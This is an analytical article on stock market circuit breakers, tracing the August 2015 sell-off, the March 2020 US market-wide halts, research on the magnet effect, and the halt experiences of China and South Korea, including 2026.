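The delay came from NYSE's partly manual openings. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca open every stock electronically at 9:30. At NYSE, a designated market maker, a firm responsible for keeping trading in a particular stock orderly, can delay the opening if the orders are badly out of balance. NYSE had opened 54% of its stocks by 9:40 on 24 August, compared with 98% by 9:35 on an average day in 2015. The designated market makers used the time to look for buyers and put in 6.4 times as much of their own money as usual.

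This was a reasonable way to find a fair opening price for an individual stock. But the longer people at NYSE took to open a falling stock, the longer the index counted it as unchanged, so their care disabled an automatic safeguard for the whole market. The index calculation left out live prices from other exchanges, which were trading the same stocks throughout.

Whether a halt would have helped is uncertain. Financial Planning's *Wall Street Can't Agree on When to Halt the U.S. Stock Market* reports that a group of advisers to the SEC was glad trading continued, since prices bounced back almost at once and a halt would have frozen them near the bottom. The group wanted the threshold for halts to be above 7%. The asset manager BlackRock thought a halt might have steadied the market and suggested that the industry consider more frequent ones.

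The advisers have the better case for the market as a whole. A 15-minute halt starting at 9:35 would have lasted until 9:50, ten minutes after SPY had regained its opening price. BlackRock's argument is stronger for the funds that were still pausing after 9:45. A halt would have given NYSE time to prepare its late openings and would have stopped stocks and funds together. But both would then have depended on the same flawed auctions to reopen.

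### Did the price limits do their job?

The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents the fund industry, blamed how trading restarted after pauses. In *Traders, Start Your Engines*, two ICI lawyers argued that the price limits had worked, because they gave every exchange the same way to stop trading in a security. But once a pause ended, each exchange followed its own rules. Some sent waiting orders back to brokers, while others held them until the primary listing exchange reopened the security, so traders could not be sure where their orders were or how the next price would be set. Wilson and colleagues also concluded that the limits worked as designed and probably reduced volatility somewhat, but that so many pauses in quick succession kept prices from recovering.

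The fund industry had reason to defend the design of its products, and NYSE had reason to play down its slow openings. Still, the evidence that reopenings did harm is fairly strong, because most pauses held back a recovery and some resulted from reference prices that bore little relation to a fund's value.

The evidence that the limits helped is weaker. They must have blocked some very bad trades, but there is no record of them. Even with the limits, 657 securities fell more than 20% below Friday's close, including about one in five of all ETPs (320).

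A pause did not help investors whose stop-loss orders had executed at those prices a few seconds earlier. Exchanges let nearly all the trades stand, so the time to correct a sale generally ended when it executed. People who saw the opportunity to buy were often too slow as well. Paul Schatz, the president of an advisory firm, told InvestmentNews that some of his funds were down 40% in the first ten minutes. He suspected a flash crash and tried to buy, but prices rebounded before he could type his orders.

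### What the exchanges changed

The exchanges had sent the SEC data on the bad starting prices in May 2015, three months before the sell-off. Amendment 10 to the LULD plan, which the SEC approved in April 2016, replaced the midpoint of the quotes with the previous day's closing price as the starting price when a stock has no opening trade. According to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Tenth Amendment* (2016), the exchanges tested the change on past data and found that it would have avoided most pauses in those stocks.

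Under Amendment 12, approved in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (Federal Register, 2017), a pause lasts until the primary listing exchange reopens the stock, even if that takes more than ten minutes, unless a technical fault prevents the exchange from reopening it. No exchange may resume trading without a price band. If the SIP's band has not arrived, an exchange may calculate its own from the same reference price.

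The listing exchanges also agreed on a common auction procedure, which NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12* describes. If buy and sell orders still don't match within the permitted price range, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and widens the range, repeating this until the auction succeeds. A fund that has dropped far below its value can then recover in one long pause instead of several short ones.

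The length of a pause therefore came to depend on the orders in the auction. One trader interviewed for the NYSE report had asked for this kind of pause, "not a time-based halt but a liquidity-based halt". A liquidity-based halt is better suited to a market where traders no longer know what a fair price is than to a firm that is still looking for a bug. Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that longer pauses also make funds harder to value while the stocks they hold are halted.

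Amendment 12 did not change the rules for cancelling erroneous trades, which had worried market makers. One of the two organisations that commented on the amendment complained that those rules still did not match the price bands. The wide opening bands, and with them the "stairs up" problem, lasted until 24 February 2020, when the exchanges stopped doubling the bands in the morning. The MWCB Working Group gives that date for the start of Amendment 18.

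NYSE stopped accepting stop-loss orders, although brokers could still offer them. From October 2015 it published the imbalance between buy and sell orders until each stock opened, instead of stopping at 9:35. It also set out to let designated market makers open more stocks electronically on volatile days, which would reduce the late openings that had delayed the index.

The index calculation appears to have changed too. The brokerage Themis Trading had warned in June 2011 that the major indexes left out most trades, since only about one in four took place on a stock's primary exchange. Themis Trading's *Phantom Indexes Finally Addressed* (2015) quotes an S&P Dow Jones consultation, opened seven weeks after the sell-off, on whether to use prices from all trading venues during the day.

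S&P Dow Jones appears to have switched to using prices from other exchanges by 16 March 2020. The index had fallen 7% by one second after 9:30 that morning, triggering the market-wide halt, when the vast majority of its stocks had not yet opened on their primary exchanges. Under the 2015 method, if stocks with a fifth of the index's weight had opened, they would have had to fall by an average of 35% to produce that result.

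## How did the market-wide halts perform in March 2020?

Before COVID-19 hit American share prices in early 2020, the market-wide halt had last triggered in 1997. It then stopped trading four times in the eight trading days from 9 to 18 March, each time because the share index that triggers it had fallen 7%. The MWCB Working Group thinks the index was probably a better guide to the market than in August 2015 because it now used prices from all exchanges, but the first halt still came about four minutes late.

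### From the index to the auctions

At 7:00 a.m. and again at 8:00, the SIP calculates the day's three index levels that would trigger a halt, and at 9:30 it starts comparing the index with them. Connault (2020), writing for the exchange operator IEX, traced what happened on Monday 9 March.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9:10 | SPY, already trading before the official opening, falls 7% below Friday's close. |
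| 9:30:01 | The index opens 3.6% down. |
| 9:30:03 | The index is down 5.6%. All 136 of its stocks listed on Nasdaq and Cboe have traded, but only 200 of the 369 listed on NYSE. |
| 9:34:13 | The index is down 7%, and the halt begins. |
| 9:44:13 | Nasdaq starts publishing the imbalance between buy and sell orders. |
| 9:49:13 | The reopening auctions begin. |
| 10:03:44 | The last S&P 500 stock, the property company UDR, has its first trade of the day. |

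Connault estimates that an index using live prices would have triggered the halt at 9:30:01. NYSE's late openings delayed the actual index, as they had in August 2015. The index now also counted regular-sized trades on any other exchange, which helped with some stocks. For example, the restaurant chain Chipotle first traded on NYSE Arca at 9:31:24. But Yum! Brands, another NYSE-listed restaurant company, had no such trade until 9:51:33, after the halt.

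In March 2020 the delay in the index only postponed the halt, because prices stayed low. In August 2015 prices recovered before the index caught up, so the market never halted. A crash that reversed within a few minutes of the opening could probably still avoid triggering a halt.

The listing exchanges relay the halt messages to the other exchanges, which takes a fraction of a second, and a few trades are still executed in that time. On 9 March, NYSE Arca matched a trade in 100 eBay shares more than 60 milliseconds after Nasdaq, where eBay is listed, had halted the stock. Connault considers the procedure a little wasteful but largely harmless. Options and futures trading stopped slightly later, and staff at the futures exchange had to stop trading by hand.

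During a 15-minute halt, the listing exchanges generally accept and cancel orders but do not match them, so some bids can be higher than some offers. Just before QQQ reopened on 9 March, the highest bid in Nasdaq's order book was $205 and the lowest offer was $187. Buyers were willing to pay $193 or more for about 25,000 shares, and sellers were willing to accept $193 or less for about the same number, so an auction at about $193 could match them.

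Traders can make better use of the 15 minutes if they have the exchanges' own data feeds. The SIP distributes almost no price information during a halt, because there are no trades and no official best quotes, so traders who rely on it alone have little idea where prices are heading.

The exchanges also ran the halt differently. NYSE Arca published order imbalances from the start, while Nasdaq waited ten minutes to do so and then received a burst of new orders. Cboe's listing exchange rejected orders in its own listed stocks until five minutes before the end. Trading firms in the MWCB Working Group recalled some initial uncertainty about such differences, which eased with experience after the first halt. Some traders probably spent part of the first halt working out the rules.

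### Four halts in eight trading days

| Date | Halt triggered | News behind the fall | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | COVID-19 spreads; oil prices collapse after Saudi Arabia plans to raise output | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | Health authorities declare a pandemic | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | More of the US economy shuts down; the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates to nearly zero | −12.2% | −12% |
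| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | Pessimism returns, and prices fall across several kinds of asset | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On all four days the index later fell well below the level at which trading had stopped, and on three of them it closed below that level. On 16 March it came within one percentage point of the second trigger, a 13% fall.

The three morning halts surprised few professionals. Before each one, the main S&P 500 futures contract had fallen to its overnight limit of 5%. SPY's price range before the opening was 8% to 10% on those mornings, compared with an average of 0.66% in January. Exchange staff were on a conference call before every halt. The halt on 18 March was different, because the market had risen after the opening and started falling only at about 10:45 a.m.

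The halt on 16 March came one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 stocks had opened on their listing exchanges. For those stocks, the reopening auction was the first of the day. Optiver, a market maker, objects in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that the halt produced two auctions back to back, one at 9:30 and another 15 minutes later, but this applies only to stocks that had already opened. Optiver proposes measuring falls from the day's opening prices instead of the previous close, with triggers at 4%, 8% and 12%.

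The Working Group's predecessor, a task force of exchanges, regulators and trading firms, also considered switching the rule on at 9:45 or setting a higher trigger for the first 15 minutes of trading. It rejected both because those minutes are often the most volatile of the day and a time when technical problems arise. After 9 March, several members had doubted the value of early halts, but they changed their minds over the next two weeks.

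### What the exchanges' study found

In September 2020 the SEC asked the exchanges to study the four halts, and the MWCB Working Group delivered its report in March 2021. The group compared the halt days with January 2020, when markets were quiet, and with a high-volatility period from 24 February to 1 May, excluding the halt days. It concluded that the rule had worked as intended and that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

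There is strong evidence that the halt mechanism worked. The exchanges halted trading promptly each time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end, though UDR took 14 and a half minutes from the start of the reopening auctions on 9 March. Stocks reopened fastest on 18 March, which the Working Group attributes to practice, a more gradual fall and every stock having already been trading that day. Connault found it remarkable that so many traders' programs could handle an event that had not happened for more than 20 years.

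The reopening auctions also attracted enough orders. They were smaller than normal opening auctions, but many stocks had already had an opening auction that morning. On the three days with early halts, the two auctions combined were on average about as large as one opening auction in January. The Working Group takes this as a sign that the halts did not make liquidity disappear.

January is a low standard, however, because investors traded five to nine times as many SPY shares before the opening on the halt days as they did then. If trading later in the day rose even half as much, auctions of ordinary size handled a much smaller share of it than usual.

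The reopening auctions also relied on a few firms. In almost every group of securities, the five firms that had traded most in January's auctions had a larger share of the reopening auctions than of the opening auctions. Firms trading with their own money, a rough proxy for market makers, had a smaller share of the reopening auctions, though it generally grew from one halt to the next, except on 18 March. If a few of those firms had withdrawn, as many market makers did in August 2015, the auctions might have gone much worse.

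Trading had paused in only three individual S&P 500 stocks before the market-wide halt on 9 March, in one before the halt on 18 March and in none on the other two days. There were more pauses after trading resumed, especially on 16 March, when most stocks had barely traded before the halt. On the three days with morning halts, most of these later pauses came as prices rose. S&P 500 stocks that had opened before the halt were less likely to pause afterwards than those that had not. The four-minute delay on 9 March may therefore have helped by letting more stocks open before the halt, although the stocks that opened late may also have been those with the worst order imbalances.

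The study's best comparison is between ETPs listed on different exchanges. After market-wide halts, NYSE Arca and Cboe's listing exchange used extendable auctions like those introduced for trading pauses after August 2015, but Nasdaq did not. Over the four days, ETPs that reopened without these auctions were more likely to pause again, both within five minutes and within 30. The funds on each exchange differed, but they faced the same news on the same days. This is evidence for extendable auctions, which Nasdaq has since adopted.

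### Did the halts calm the market?

The claim that the halts calmed the market rests mainly on quote volatility, which was unusually high on the halt days and dropped soon after the reopening auctions. The Working Group measured quote volatility as the second-to-second change in the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask.

The study is inconsistent about how far volatility dropped. In the main text, it falls close to the level of the high-volatility period, but in the list of conclusions it falls to the level of January 2020. The main text is probably right, because it describes only ETPs as returning to nearly January's level, and even they had brief spikes around midday on 12 and 18 March. On that reading, volatility on the halt days fell from extraordinary levels but remained high.

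Quote volatility might have fallen without the halts. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, when quotes are usually most volatile, and quotes normally settle as trading continues. Halts also trigger at extreme moments, which tend to be followed by less extreme ones. On 24 August 2015, with no market-wide halt, SPY was back above its opening price within ten minutes.

The Working Group would have needed days with similar falls but no halt to separate the effect of the halts from the way markets usually settle after a large fall. The closest candidate is 11 March 2020, when the index fell as much as 6.07% but did not reach the trigger. The Working Group cites that day as evidence that the trigger did not pull prices towards it, but otherwise groups it with many milder days in the high-volatility period. One day would not be enough to establish the halts' effect, but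 it would be a fairer comparison than a ten-week average.

Only the halt on 18 March avoids the problem of the opening, because it came in the middle of the day, but it offers little support for the claim. In the minutes before it, the number of shares available at the best quotes was close to January's level for most groups of securities. The Brady report justified halts on the grounds that selling can exhaust the market's buyers, and these figures do not suggest that this had happened. After trading resumed, the index fell almost three percentage points further before recovering. The halt may have helped that recovery, but the data do not show that it did.

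The four halts are also a small sample. They occurred within eight trading days during the same crisis, and traders learned from each one, so they amount to fewer than four independent tests. The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, studied the same halts and found that stock returns stabilised on average, according to Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022). That study adds another method of analysis but doesn't enlarge the sample.

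The exchanges also had an interest in the answer, because they wrote and run the halt rule and were effectively judging their own work. Their advisers came from BlackRock, Morgan Stanley and four large trading firms (Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street and Virtu Financial). The exchanges are best placed to know whether messages arrived and auctions worked, and they published enough data for others to question their conclusions. But their finding of no harm leaves out investors who wanted to sell during a halt and could do so only later, at a lower price.

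The study therefore shows that American exchanges can stop and restart the whole stock market without making things obviously worse, which was far from certain beforehand. It is still unclear whether trading was calmer than it would have been without the halts.

### No fault to correct

All four halts followed real bad news, and the trading systems mostly did what their designers intended. Nobody could correct the cause of the falls during a 15-minute halt. The government's responses took days and did not always work at first. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates on Sunday 15 March, and the index fell 12% the next day. On 17 March the Fed announced a lending facility, the administration backed payments to individuals, and the index rose 6%.

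The further falls after each halt do not show that the halts failed. If investors have good reason to think companies are worth 10% less, a halt at 7% should not stop prices from falling the full 10%. At best, it makes the rest of the fall more orderly.

A software fault would test the halts differently. If a faulty program pushed the whole index down 7% and its owner stopped it during the halt, the reason for the low prices would be gone, and most prices should recover in the reopening auctions.

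The March halts provide little evidence of how well people could correct an automated failure during a halt. There was no faulty program to find, and on three of the four days futures had fallen overnight, giving traders hours of warning before a halt that lasted only 15 minutes. The Working Group acknowledges that a future halt may come without such warning, for example if news breaks just as the market opens.

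Connault looked for signs that people had used the time the halts gave them. Computers do not need 15 minutes to run an auction, so he reasons that long halts are designed for humans. In the order data, he found moments when traders suddenly cancelled many orders together while nothing else was happening in the market. People may have been intervening, but the cancellations could equally have come from programs following a rule. He concludes that only the traders can say whether the time was useful.

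### What changed afterwards

The overnight limit on S&P 500 futures caused more trouble than the halts did. Once the futures fell 5%, nobody could trade them at a lower price, although they officially remained open. SPY had no such limit and kept falling. According to Optiver, the two prices drifted more than 2% apart, and each time the limit lifted at the opening, the futures dropped to SPY's level. SPY's share of trading in S&P 500 products, normally about 4%, rose to 20% during these episodes. Many investors had no practical way to switch from futures to SPY, so they could not hedge.

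This was a particular problem for automated trading because the futures still counted as open, so many risk and pricing systems could not easily detect that the price was no longer meaningful. An explicit halt would have signalled this, so Optiver wanted the exchange to replace the overnight limit with a ten-minute halt and a five-minute auction.

CME, the exchange that runs these futures, made two smaller changes on 12 October 2020, both on the advice of the task force. It widened the overnight limit from 5% to 7%, to match the first trigger for stocks, and added a narrower moving limit of 3.5%. It also shortened the futures halt that accompanies a 15-minute stock market halt to ten minutes, so that traders can use futures prices in the stock auctions during the last five. This gives stock traders better information but leaves futures traders five minutes less to find out what has gone wrong.

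Testing expanded as well. The SIPs rehearse market-wide halts four times a year, and each exchange must join at least two. Most trading firms had only been encouraged to take part, although NYSE had required some of its members to do so since 2018. The MWCB Working Group recommended that every exchange require its designated firms to take part at least once a year. The firms would also have to confirm that they can receive halt messages, or have tried to, and that they sent orders after the simulated halt as they normally would.

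While preparing a rehearsal in 2019, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for opening the market on the day after a 20% fall. They also found that one SIP would have rejected the listing exchanges' closing prices if a halt lasted until the end of the day. They corrected both problems in March 2020, the month the index fell 12% in a day. These were faults in an automated system, and people had months to fix them because they were found through a test before a crash.

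The SEC (2022) opened proceedings on NYSE's first version of the testing rule because it did not provide for continuing review of the halt's design or require NYSE itself to take part in tests. NYSE amended the proposal in February 2022, and the SEC approved it the following month. The 2012 thresholds, until then a pilot, became permanent unchanged. The SEC also recorded that the options exchanges had meanwhile changed their systems to remove the delay in their own halts.

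In March 2021, there was still no outside organisation calculating the index independently. S&P Dow Jones calculates it separately at three data centres, in New Jersey, Chicago and London, and compares the results, but an error in the company's own method could affect all three. The Working Group called this a single point of failure and recommended an independent backup, which the company said it intended to set up.

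### The record since 2020

No US market-wide halt appears to have occurred since 18 March 2020. The market came close in April 2025, after President Trump announced broad tariffs. The S&P 500 fell as much as 3.6% early on 3 April, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump tariffs rattle markets, S&P 500 eyes 7% circuit breaker threshold* (2025), and about 6% the next day.

The worst day since then was 5 November 2026. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026) reported that a sell-off in chip and AI shares took the S&P 500 down 4.4% to 7,353.73. The first halt would have been triggered at about 7,150, some 200 points lower. The Nasdaq Composite, which has more technology stocks, lost 5.5%, but the halt rule uses only the S&P 500.

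Later falls were smaller. The S&P 500 closed down 3.7% on 20 November (Associated Press, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*, 2026) and 1.47% on 4 December (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026). The index may have been lower during the day, but a market-wide halt would have been widely reported. The earlier reopening of futures has therefore not yet been tested in a real halt.

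## Does the prospect of a halt make a fall faster?

A halt can affect trading before it starts, because traders know the thresholds in advance. They may rush to act before the halt, which moves prices towards the threshold faster. This is called the magnet effect. If it is strong, a circuit breaker helps to cause the falls that trigger it.

Suppose a fund manager has to raise cash today. She planned to sell her shares in small batches over the afternoon, so as not to push the price down. At 1:00 p.m. the S&P 500 is down 6.5%. If it falls another half a percentage point, she will be unable to sell for 15 minutes, and prices may be much lower afterwards. Selling everything now would cost her 0.5% more than selling gradually. It is worth doing if

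**probability of a halt × cost of being unable to trade > extra cost of selling at once**

If being unable to sell during a halt would cost an investor 5% of the value of her shares, she should sell once she thinks the chance of a halt is above 10%. When the index was down 2%, a halt was unlikely and she could wait. Her sale now pushes the index closer to the 7% fall that triggers a halt, which gives other investors more reason to sell quickly too.

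Buyers have a similar reason to hold back, and some market makers gave it for buying less on 24 August 2015.

Subrahmanyam modelled the sellers' side of this argument in 1994, and Jian, Zhu and colleagues summarise the model in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. In the model, traders who have to trade for reasons of their own, such as a need for cash, spread their orders over time when there is no circuit breaker. When there is one, they bring orders forward as the price nears the limit, which makes prices more variable and a halt more likely.

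### How a halt can speed up a fall without panic

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the prospect of a halt can make a fall faster even if nobody panics and the market has no other flaws. An early draft with the same title (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) sets out the mechanism.

The model has one stock, which pays a single dividend at the end of the day, and a safe bond. News about the dividend arrives continuously. Two groups of investors trade with each other. The first judges the dividend's expected growth correctly. The second overreacts, becoming more optimistic after good news and more pessimistic after bad. In symbols,

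**dividend: dD = μD dt + σD dZ**

**second group's error about growth: dδ = −κ(δ − δ̄) dt + ν dZ**

Here Z is the random flow of news, μ is the true growth rate and σ is the size of the shocks. The second group believes growth is μ + δ. Its error δ jumps with the news by an amount that depends on ν, then drifts back towards its average, δ̄, at a speed set by κ.

The two groups trade because they disagree. After bad news, the second group is pessimistic and sells shares to the first, which borrows to buy them. Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth.

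With a circuit breaker, the market closes for the rest of the day once the price falls by a set percentage. Nobody can then sell shares until the dividend arrives. An optimist who still owed money could lose everything if the dividend turned out very low. The model's investors never accept that risk, so the optimists pay off all their loans by the time the market closes. They have to sell shares to do this, and only the pessimists can buy them, so the price has to fall to what the pessimists will pay, even if the pessimists own only a small part of the market's wealth.

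The optimists expect this and start to reduce their borrowing as the price nears the threshold. The price moves from the weighted average towards the pessimists' valuation, so each piece of bad news lowers it more than it would without the rule. This raises volatility near the threshold.

As a simplified example, suppose the optimists think a share is worth $100, the pessimists think it is worth $95, and bad news lowers both valuations by the same percentage. The optimists own 80% of the wealth, so the price is $99. A rule that closes the market after a 7% fall would close it at $92.07. Without the rule, valuations would have to fall by 7% for the price to reach that level, but with it the market closes when the pessimists' valuation reaches $92.07, which takes a fall of only 3.1%.

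| Fall that closes the market | Bad news needed to reach that price without the rule | Bad news needed with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 7% | 7% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 16.6% |

The example shows why narrow thresholds are riskier, although its $5 disagreement is larger than one would expect over a single day and it ignores the rule's effect on the opening price. It also shows why the rule amplifies volatility more when the pessimists own less, a result that surprised Chen, Petukhov and Wang. If the pessimists owned 5% of the wealth instead of 20%, the price would start closer to the optimists' valuation and have further to fall, and bad news worth less than 2.4% would close the market at the 7% threshold.

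In the full model, the effect is negligible when the price is far from the threshold and generally grows as the price gets closer. It disappears when the price is almost at the threshold, because the price would almost certainly have reached that level anyway. Volatility rises more early in the day, when a closure would last longer. The rule makes very large daily price ranges less common, but it makes medium-sized ones more common and raises typical volatility.

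Regulators will therefore underestimate how often a circuit breaker will trigger if they choose its threshold by counting how often prices fell that far in years without one, and they may set the threshold too tight.

Whether a halt leaves investors better or worse off depends on why they trade. A halt does harm when it blocks trades that move risk to people more willing to bear it. But it may help investors who overreact to news, by preventing them from betting on mistaken beliefs. The 2017 draft emphasised the loss of risk sharing and concluded that halts reduce welfare. The published paper concludes that they can raise or lower it, depending on which motive matters more.

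By design, the model leaves out most of the reasons for having halts. It has no market makers who run short of information, no exchange system failures and no faulty trading programs. It also assumes that a halt lasts until the end of the day. After a 15-minute halt, the optimists could soon borrow and trade again, so they would have less reason to sell beforehand. The model therefore fits the American 20% halt better than the 7% one.

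### What American futures prices show

Halts are rare in the United States, so researchers have few to study, but the model also predicts how prices behave when a halt is close. Vereckey's article for MIT's business school, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, describes how Chen and colleagues tested this prediction. They used individual trades in the main S&P 500 futures contract from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold.

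The results broadly matched the model. As prices neared the threshold, volatility and trading volume rose, and large price moves were more often downward. Volatility also rose faster the closer prices got to the threshold.

The effect of an approaching halt is hard to isolate because a market's distance from the threshold also measures how far it has fallen that day. A market one percentage point from a halt has already lost 6%, and markets that have fallen that far tend to be volatile with or without a circuit breaker. Such falls were also rare outside March 2020, so the observations closest to the threshold probably come from only a few days.

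Under the American rule, the 7% threshold no longer applies from 3:25 p.m., so falls before and after that time could be compared. If fear of a halt speeds up selling, an index already down 6% should reach 7% faster at 2:30 than at 3:30. But falls of that size late in the day are too rare for a reliable test.

Any magnet effect in March 2020 also seems not to have disrupted the market. Chen told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the S&P 500 approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

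### China's four-day experiment

China adopted a much tighter rule. Its CSI 300 index, which covers 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 45% between June and August 2015. The securities regulator consulted the public in September and introduced market-wide circuit breakers on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the index in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

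Both thresholds triggered on the first trading day, Monday 4 January, and again on Thursday.

| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading stops | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

On 4 January the index took more than two hours of trading to lose the first 5% and about six minutes to lose the next two percentage points. On 7 January trading lasted less than 15 minutes in total. Over the four days, according to Jian and colleagues, the stock market lost more than 10%. The regulator suspended the rule from 8 January.

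The fund manager's calculation explains why sellers might have rushed after each reopening. The next threshold was only two percentage points away, and anyone who hadn't sold before the market reached it would have to wait until the following day. But the speed of the second fall is by itself weak evidence that sellers were rushing to beat the next halt, because sell orders could have built up during the first one and the news may have been getting worse.

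Jian and colleagues looked for better evidence in second-by-second prices of stock-index futures. As the index fell towards a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones, even after controlling for recent returns, volatility and liquidity. They also examined a period without circuit breakers in which the index moved far enough to have triggered one. Being close to the would-be threshold in that period made no significant difference to the chance of a jump.

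This comparison makes the Chinese study more persuasive than the American one, although its evidence still comes from only four trading days and two crashes. Jian and colleagues argue that no major economic news came out on those days, so the new rule was the main difference from the calm weeks before. That is a strong assumption, because the market had lost almost half its value the previous summer.

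The one difference from the model is that Chen and colleagues predict rising volatility near the threshold, while Jian and colleagues found that volatility stayed roughly stable, as did the probability that the next price change would be downward. But their measure of volatility deliberately leaves out jumps, so if the extra selling came in bursts, it would appear in their count of jumps instead.

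They also found that demand for immediate trading rose before the halts, while the supply of waiting orders did not change significantly. This suggests that traders in a hurry mattered more than market makers withdrawing. Many market makers described the reverse happening in New York in August 2015.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility and speculation. They link the magnet effect to unequal information and a shortage of liquidity. Individual investors dominate trading in China, so the findings may not apply to markets where professional firms do most of the trading.

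### South Korea's repeated halts in 2026

South Korea has had more market-wide halts in 2026 than the United States has had since it introduced them in 1988. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), trading stops for 20 minutes once the KOSPI, the country's main share index, has been down more than 8% for over a minute. A ten-minute auction follows. A 15% fall triggers a second halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

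The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) counts the halt on 29 July as the year's eighth. Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) reports another on 15 October, when trading also stopped on the smaller KOSDAQ market. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) counts the halt on 6 November as the tenth. The true total may be eleven, because The Korea Times had labelled a halt on 13 July the seventh and halts followed on both 28 and 29 July, which would make the 29 July halt the ninth. No later halt appears to have occurred by early December.

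Some of these halts provide little evidence about the magnet effect. On 6 November, after a sharp overnight fall on Wall Street, trading stopped at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after the opening, so sellers had hardly any time to watch the market approach the threshold.

Halts later in the day are more informative. On 23 June trading stopped at 2:33 p.m. with the index down 8.07%, according to NewsTomato's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커…올해 네번째 발동* (2026). The day's loss grew to about 10%. *하루 만에 상승폭 다시 반납한 코스피… 올해만 5번째 서킷브레이커* (김, 2026) reports that three days later the index again fell far enough to trigger a halt but ended only about 5% down. A recovery like this would be expected if fear of the halt had pushed prices too low, but it is also common in volatile markets, so it does not establish the cause.

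The magnet effect cannot explain the whole decline. The KOSPI lost nearly half its value in five months, falling from about 9,000 in late June to about 4,700 on 25 November. If traders had merely sold early to avoid a halt, prices should have recovered once they could trade freely again. The lasting loss suggests that investors had decided the companies were worth less.

Korea also has a weaker device, the sidecar, which triggers far more often. It is a five-minute suspension of program trading, in which computers send orders for many stocks together. On the main market it triggers when KOSPI 200 futures have been up or down 5% for at least a minute. 이데일리's *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다* (2026) counts 62 KOSPI sidecars by 25 November, compared with 60 in the previous 24 years combined.

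*Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports critics' complaint that investors rush to place orders before a sidecar begins. On 28 and 29 July, sidecars failed to stop falls that later triggered full halts. The complaint is plausible, but it is not a measurement of how investors behaved. A sidecar stops only program orders in the direction of the move, and individual investors and futures traders can keep trading. Being caught by a sidecar is therefore much less harmful than being caught by a full halt, so investors should have less reason to sell early.

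Others think the critics are blaming the device for an ordinary correction. Lee quotes the economist Shin Se-don, who says that nobody complained while the market was rising abnormally and that some fall was inevitable.

The Korea Exchange defends sidecars as a buffer between futures and shares. In July it rejected, for now, calls to abolish them, but said it would improve the rules if necessary (박, 2026, *"올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산*). In *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026), market experts called the current rules, which date from 2001, outdated. There appears to have been no rule change since, and no formal study of the 2026 halts.

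Korea's experience shows that a threshold can become too tight without anyone changing it. In Vereckey's article, Chen advises setting thresholds relative to how much a market normally moves in response to news. An 8% fall is extraordinary in a calm year, but in a year when futures have moved 5% on dozens of days, ordinary trading often brings the market within a few percentage points of a halt.

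### Evidence against a magnet effect

In *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, Sifat and Mohamad (2020) describe findings from other markets as inconsistent and hard to generalise, partly because exchanges' rules differ so much. Most studies examine limits on single stocks, and many early ones used daily prices, which cannot show what traders did in the minutes before a halt.

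The largest body of contrary evidence comes from Europe, where exchanges briefly interrupt trading in a single security if its next trade would fall outside a set price range. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 of these interruptions on two major trading venues and found no magnet effect. Trading activity, volatility and the aggressiveness of orders gradually declined as prices neared the threshold, and before downward interruptions prices even began to reverse.

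Clapham found that traders did not hurry, whether the exchange disclosed its limits or kept them secret, and at different levels of high-frequency trading. Not knowing where the limits were therefore probably doesn't explain their behavior. A more likely explanation is that a short interruption in one stock does traders little harm, because they can sell a few minutes later and hedge with other securities in the meantime.

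The European results are therefore a better guide to LULD than to market-wide halts. Sifat and Mohamad consider LULD a variant of the European system. A market-wide halt stops trading in a stock and its closest substitutes together, so traders have more reason to trade before it starts.

The MWCB Working Group argued that the threshold for American market-wide halts had not drawn prices towards it, citing the further falls after the March 2020 halts and the near miss on 11 March.

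Prices can keep falling after a halt even if the prospect of the halt made traders sell early. Suppose bad news will eventually take the index down 10% under any rules. Without a circuit breaker, it would pass 7% at 11:00. If traders rush to sell before a halt, it reaches 7% at 10:40, trading stops for 15 minutes, and the fall then continues to 10%. The final price is the same, but people trying to correct a fault would lose 20 minutes before the threshold and gain only 15 from the halt.

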